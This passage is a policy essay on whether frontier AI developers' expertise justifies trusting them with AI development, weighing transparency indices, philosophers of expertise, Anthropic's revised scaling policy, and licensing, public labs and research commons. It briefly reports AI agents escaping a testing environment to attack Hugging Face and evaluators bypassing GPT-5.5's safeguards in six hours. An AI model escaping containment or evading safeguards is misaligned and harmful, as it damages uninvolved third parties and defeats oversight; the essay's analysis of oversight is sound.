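| Embedded evaluators | Internal records and some contact with staff | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms set by each company |

Developers write California's reports themselves, so the reports are only as reliable as the developer's understanding and candour. The EU's powers go further, because the Commission can ask for documents that a developer would rather not share. The Commission still needs staff who know which documents to ask for and how to interpret them, and few people outside the companies have that experience.

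A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose internal records. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand records that show who noticed what and when, but this could take years, and the records would cover only matters relevant to the case.

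### What developers publish unprompted

Evaluators without a contract or a court order have to rely on what the companies publish, and by one measure those companies have become more secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about their data, computing and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies. *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (Stanford University, 2025) puts their average score at 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that they disclosed nothing about their training data or the risks of their models.

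The average score would probably have dropped somewhat even if every company had published as much as before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter versions of several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney.

The individual scores are more useful for judging what an outsider can learn. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on disclosure of how it acquired training data. OpenAI had said that it trained o3 and o4-mini on public internet material and on information from partners, users, and its own trainers. A newcomer could have guessed all of that and would still not know which texts OpenAI chose or how much of each it used.

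## Whether knowing more is a reason to trust private developers

Some people who believe that frontier developers understand AI better than anyone else conclude that governments should leave frontier development to them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers know materially more about advanced AI than anyone else does.
2. This knowledge cannot reach a public body in time to be of use.
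3. The developers will use it in the public interest.
4. Therefore governments should leave frontier development to them.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If developers know little more than others, their knowledge is no reason to prefer them. If a public body could learn the same things in time, it could check the developers' decisions or make them itself. If developers would not use their knowledge for the public, knowing more only enables them to do more harm. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and thinks them independent, should be only 51 per cent sure that all three are true. If a premise is false, it does not follow that governments should take over, because there may be other arguments for private development, such as the benefits of competition.

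*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out a political version of this argument, directed against democracy: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. The premise that knowledge should bring power is explicit in this version. It is also needed to get from the third premise of the argument for developers to its conclusion, but there it is left unstated.

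### Which decisions the knowledge helps with

The first premise, that developers know more, is partly true. They see their models months before others do and hold most of the records of how those models behave. Their lead in explaining why capabilities appear is much smaller, and their own models have surprised them badly.

How much a developer's extra knowledge matters depends on the decision. Its engineers are the best people to judge whether a faltering training run will recover, but their knowledge does less to settle whether to release a model that can break into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged the company to release it to everyone, with strict refusals on hacking. He argued that a developer learns much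 more about a model that way, and that keeping a model for internal use has risks of its own. Both sides knew far more about such models than the public did, but they still disagreed, partly about facts and partly about which risks to accept on other people's behalf.

### Whether a public body could learn in time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislatures rarely do anything important in that time, and no audit has yet been completed under Illinois's audit law.

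But outsiders have gained this knowledge quickly whenever developers allowed it. METR needed only weeks inside Anthropic to form its own view of the company's research, and AISI needed only hours to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. Both lacked authority, however, and Transformer objected that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to evaluators.

Governments have also passed up chances to acquire this knowledge. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its testing centre, CAISI, but changed its mind while he was going through the formalities of joining. Whatever its reasons, the department was evidently able to find a willing insider.

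The second premise is therefore plausible for the craft of training, which takes years of practice, but weak for evidence about a particular model's risks, where developers cause much of the delay by deciding who sees that evidence. A company that withholds evidence from a public body cannot reasonably cite that body's ignorance as a reason to trust the company.

### Relying on experts nobody can check

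The third premise requires the public to trust people whose evidence it mostly cannot see, which is less unusual than it sounds. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it if she has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons to believe it. Because only the expert can judge whether a layperson's objections are sound, it is sometimes irrational for the layperson to insist on thinking for herself.

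Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams measured about 300,000 events to find 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Similarly, executives who approve the release of a frontier model must rely on specialists whose work they could not repeat.

Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is protecting colleagues. He adds that these faults matter less among peers, because peers can test each other's arguments and will discover the faults.

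Secrecy weakens that safeguard in AI. The people best able to check OpenAI's unpublished evidence are either paid by OpenAI or work for rivals and cannot see it. When the SmolLM3 team found a faulty random seed in its training run, it disclosed the mistake publicly. A frontier developer that made a similar mistake would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and if it did, outsiders would overestimate its competence. Physicists earn deference partly by letting other physicists check their work, so a developer that keeps its work secret has less claim to deference.

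### How a layperson can choose whom to believe

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that laypeople can do better than trust experts blindly. He lists five kinds of evidence about an expert: the arguments she gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of her, her interests, and her track record.

Arguments are the least accessible, because a layperson cannot judge most of the premises. Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. This does not work well when one side has redacted its evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's report, because critics cannot object to what they have not seen.

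Agreement is worth less than a simple count suggests. If X and Y stand for two experts endorsing a claim H, the strength of their joint support is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the two endorsements are if H is true than if H is false. Suppose the first expert would endorse H 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds, so someone who was 50 per cent confident in H should now be 67 per cent confident. If the second expert would follow her 90 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, his agreement adds no evidence. If he would follow her 90 per cent of the time when H is true but only 45 per cent when it is false, his agreement should raise confidence to 80 per cent.

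In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle about followers does not hold in general, and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. We can learn something from a follower who chooses carefully whom to follow.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call to slow down. Elon Musk said only "Dario is right", which added little. Sam Altman's support carried more weight because OpenAI had its own records of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that the company had been discussing the matter for weeks. But these companies compete for the same investors and hire each other's staff, so they could easily make the same mistake.

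### Interests and track records

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs to show how interests can influence research. Analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may simply have sponsored analyses of more promising drugs, but a reader with no other information would still have had good reason to check who funded an analysis.

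The sums are much larger in AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. Amodei had described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz.

It is hard to say which way these interests push, because a developer can attract customers by calling its model safe and investors by calling it dangerously powerful. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's essay, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos a few months earlier. Actions that hurt a developer's own business are better evidence than warnings or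 reassurance. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model probably does some harm to its business, although a leading company loses less from a delay if its rivals slow down too.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. For example, people who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens. The table applies this test to five developers and shows what outside evaluators have been able to see.

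| Developer | What outsiders could check | Result | Access for METR and others in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claims about Mythos Preview's hacking | Held up for working attacks, only partly checkable for finding flaws | Nearly the same as its own risk staff |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5's safeguards | AISI got round them in six hours and could not verify the fix | Broad records, limited contact with staff |
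| Google | Promotional material for Bard, 2023 | Contained a factual error | Internal models for one study |
| Meta | Maverick's high place on Chatbot Arena | The released version ranked far lower | Internal models for one study |
| xAI | Disclosures about training data and risks, 2025 | It made none | Not in that study |

One case per company is far too few to rank the companies, and the entry for Google is old and trivial. The cases also show different things. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are evidence that the company can measure hacking ability, but very little evidence of whether it would give up revenue to protect the public.

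Track records are especially weak evidence about catastrophes. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a disaster. Even if each release had carried a 5 per cent risk of disaster, there would have been about a one in five chance of avoiding one every time. The next model will also be more capable than the earlier ones, so even a long record without disasters may not apply to it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should stop looking for ways laypeople can settle disputes between experts. Goldman ends more hopefully by asking what kinds of intermediary could help the public trust experts for good reasons. METR and AISI are roughly that kind of intermediary, so a government does not have to judge developers as a complete novice would.

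### The case for careful developers

The strongest reason to expect developers to serve the public is that some were founded to do so. In 2023 Anthropic justified building frontier models by arguing that the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A safety group without such models would be studying the wrong systems. If others will build them anyway, it is better for careful people to be among the leading developers.

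The current version of this case relies more on setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that developers would compete on safety in a "race to the top". He warns that not building the technology would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the risks depend on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

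Amodei also says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. His more serious objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place.

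There is some evidence that rivals copy safety practices. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. They also say the frameworks influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic (2026) says it wants such rules to be "exportable". OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. None of this shows that the race to the top has reduced risk by more than the race for capability has increased it, and nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

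### The promise to pause

In that first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This was the company's best-known promise, and it implied that Anthropic would otherwise pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the policy without that promise.

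Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought that sufficient regulation was unlikely and that the strictest security standards were not yet possible.

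The promise was never absolute. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being recklessly close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

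Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it promises less and will add more safeguards if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards and introduced a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

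Anthropic may have been right about competition, and publishing its reasons is some evidence of good faith. But the episode counts against the third premise in two ways. A developer's promise to act in the public interest may last only as long as competition from its rivals allows. Anthropic also admitted that its own rules had given it an incentive to understate what its models could do, which is what the public most needs it to report accurately.

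Less than seven months later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. This is consistent with the February decision, since he still did not propose that Anthropic stop alone. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

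Anthropic perhaps has the best claim of any developer to be trusted, but it does not defend the conclusion of the four-step argument either, and it thinks trust is not enough. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that the company wants governments to have authority to intervene when deploying an AI system presents significant risks. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz says he presents them as a minimum.

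### What makes the developer boss?

Even if all three premises were true, the philosopher David Estlund would reject the conclusion. In a 2006 debate at Cato Unbound, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and called inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy."

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, agrees that doctors know better than patients what treatment is needed, but says their right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so political power needs another justification. He thinks this justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, though it need not satisfy people who are crazy or vicious. Reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are, so a claim to know best fails this test even when it is true.

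*On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) accepts that bosses can be legitimate. It compares democracy with a jury trial. People should normally respect a verdict even if it is wrong, because the trial tends to reach the right answer by a procedure that reasonable people can accept. A coin flip would be just as fair but would have no such authority, so a public procedure must also be reasonably well informed to have authority.

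In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspected that Estlund's test was circular. Caplan's later post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents a different reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who thinks incompetence can disqualify people from power even if expertise does not entitle anyone to it. Applied to AI, Brennan's argument would be a reason to keep decisions away from an ignorant regulator, but not a reason to give them to Anthropic. A government could also answer it by hiring better staff.

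Estlund was writing about states, and a company that sells a chatbot does not order anyone to obey it. But his objection still applies where a developer's decisions impose risks on people who never agreed to bear them. OpenAI's customers accept its terms, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test of hacking agents. The objection therefore leaves developers free to do the engineering but gives others a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

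### What other arrangements would do with the knowledge

Licensing with audits would leave most of the know-how with developers. A developer would need a public authority's permission to train or release certain models, and auditors would see enough of its records to judge the risks. METR's work suggests that skilled outsiders can judge a model's risks without being able to build it. Critics say that licences protect established companies, which can afford the paperwork, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Auditors could also miss what a company does not show them. A licensing authority would therefore need the right to question staff and the power to refuse permission, which embedded evaluators do not have.

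A government could run its own laboratory, build frontier models and learn from its own mistakes. This would be the equal-funds test with public money, and the company histories suggest that it might take one to three years if the laboratory could hire experienced people. Many of them would have to come from the current developers, at salaries that few governments pay. In a public laboratory, however, they would have different incentives and could advise regulators without harming an employer's share price. Public ownership would not guarantee openness, since the American weapons laboratories also worked for the public and kept their craft secret for decades.

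Nationalisation would transfer more of the knowledge at once. The government would get the code, the records of failed experiments and any staff who stayed. If many resigned, it would lose the judgement needed to use the files. Its motives would also have to pass the same test as a private owner's. In April 2026 the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, so the government did not have a single view of the public interest. If the state owned the frontier developers, it would be both developer and regulator, and could hide its mistakes as easily as a company could.

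Open research would spread the knowledge. In July 2026 the computer scientist and entrepreneur Konwinski proposed a research commons in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. It would have public and philanthropic money, access to the best models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. He argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that many people must be able to look for them. He illustrates the danger of concentration with an Anthropic policy that could worsen answers, without notice, for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

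Konwinski admits that a commons could not match the largest developers' budgets, though he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. Without those budgets, the commons would probably miss what can be learned only from the largest training runs. The more serious objection is that openness also spreads dangerous know-how. A cheaper way to train a capable model helps attackers as well as universities, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Konwinski takes these dangers seriously and does not want unconditional openness, but he does not explain which results the commons should withhold or who would decide. The commons would need its own gatekeepers to withhold any.
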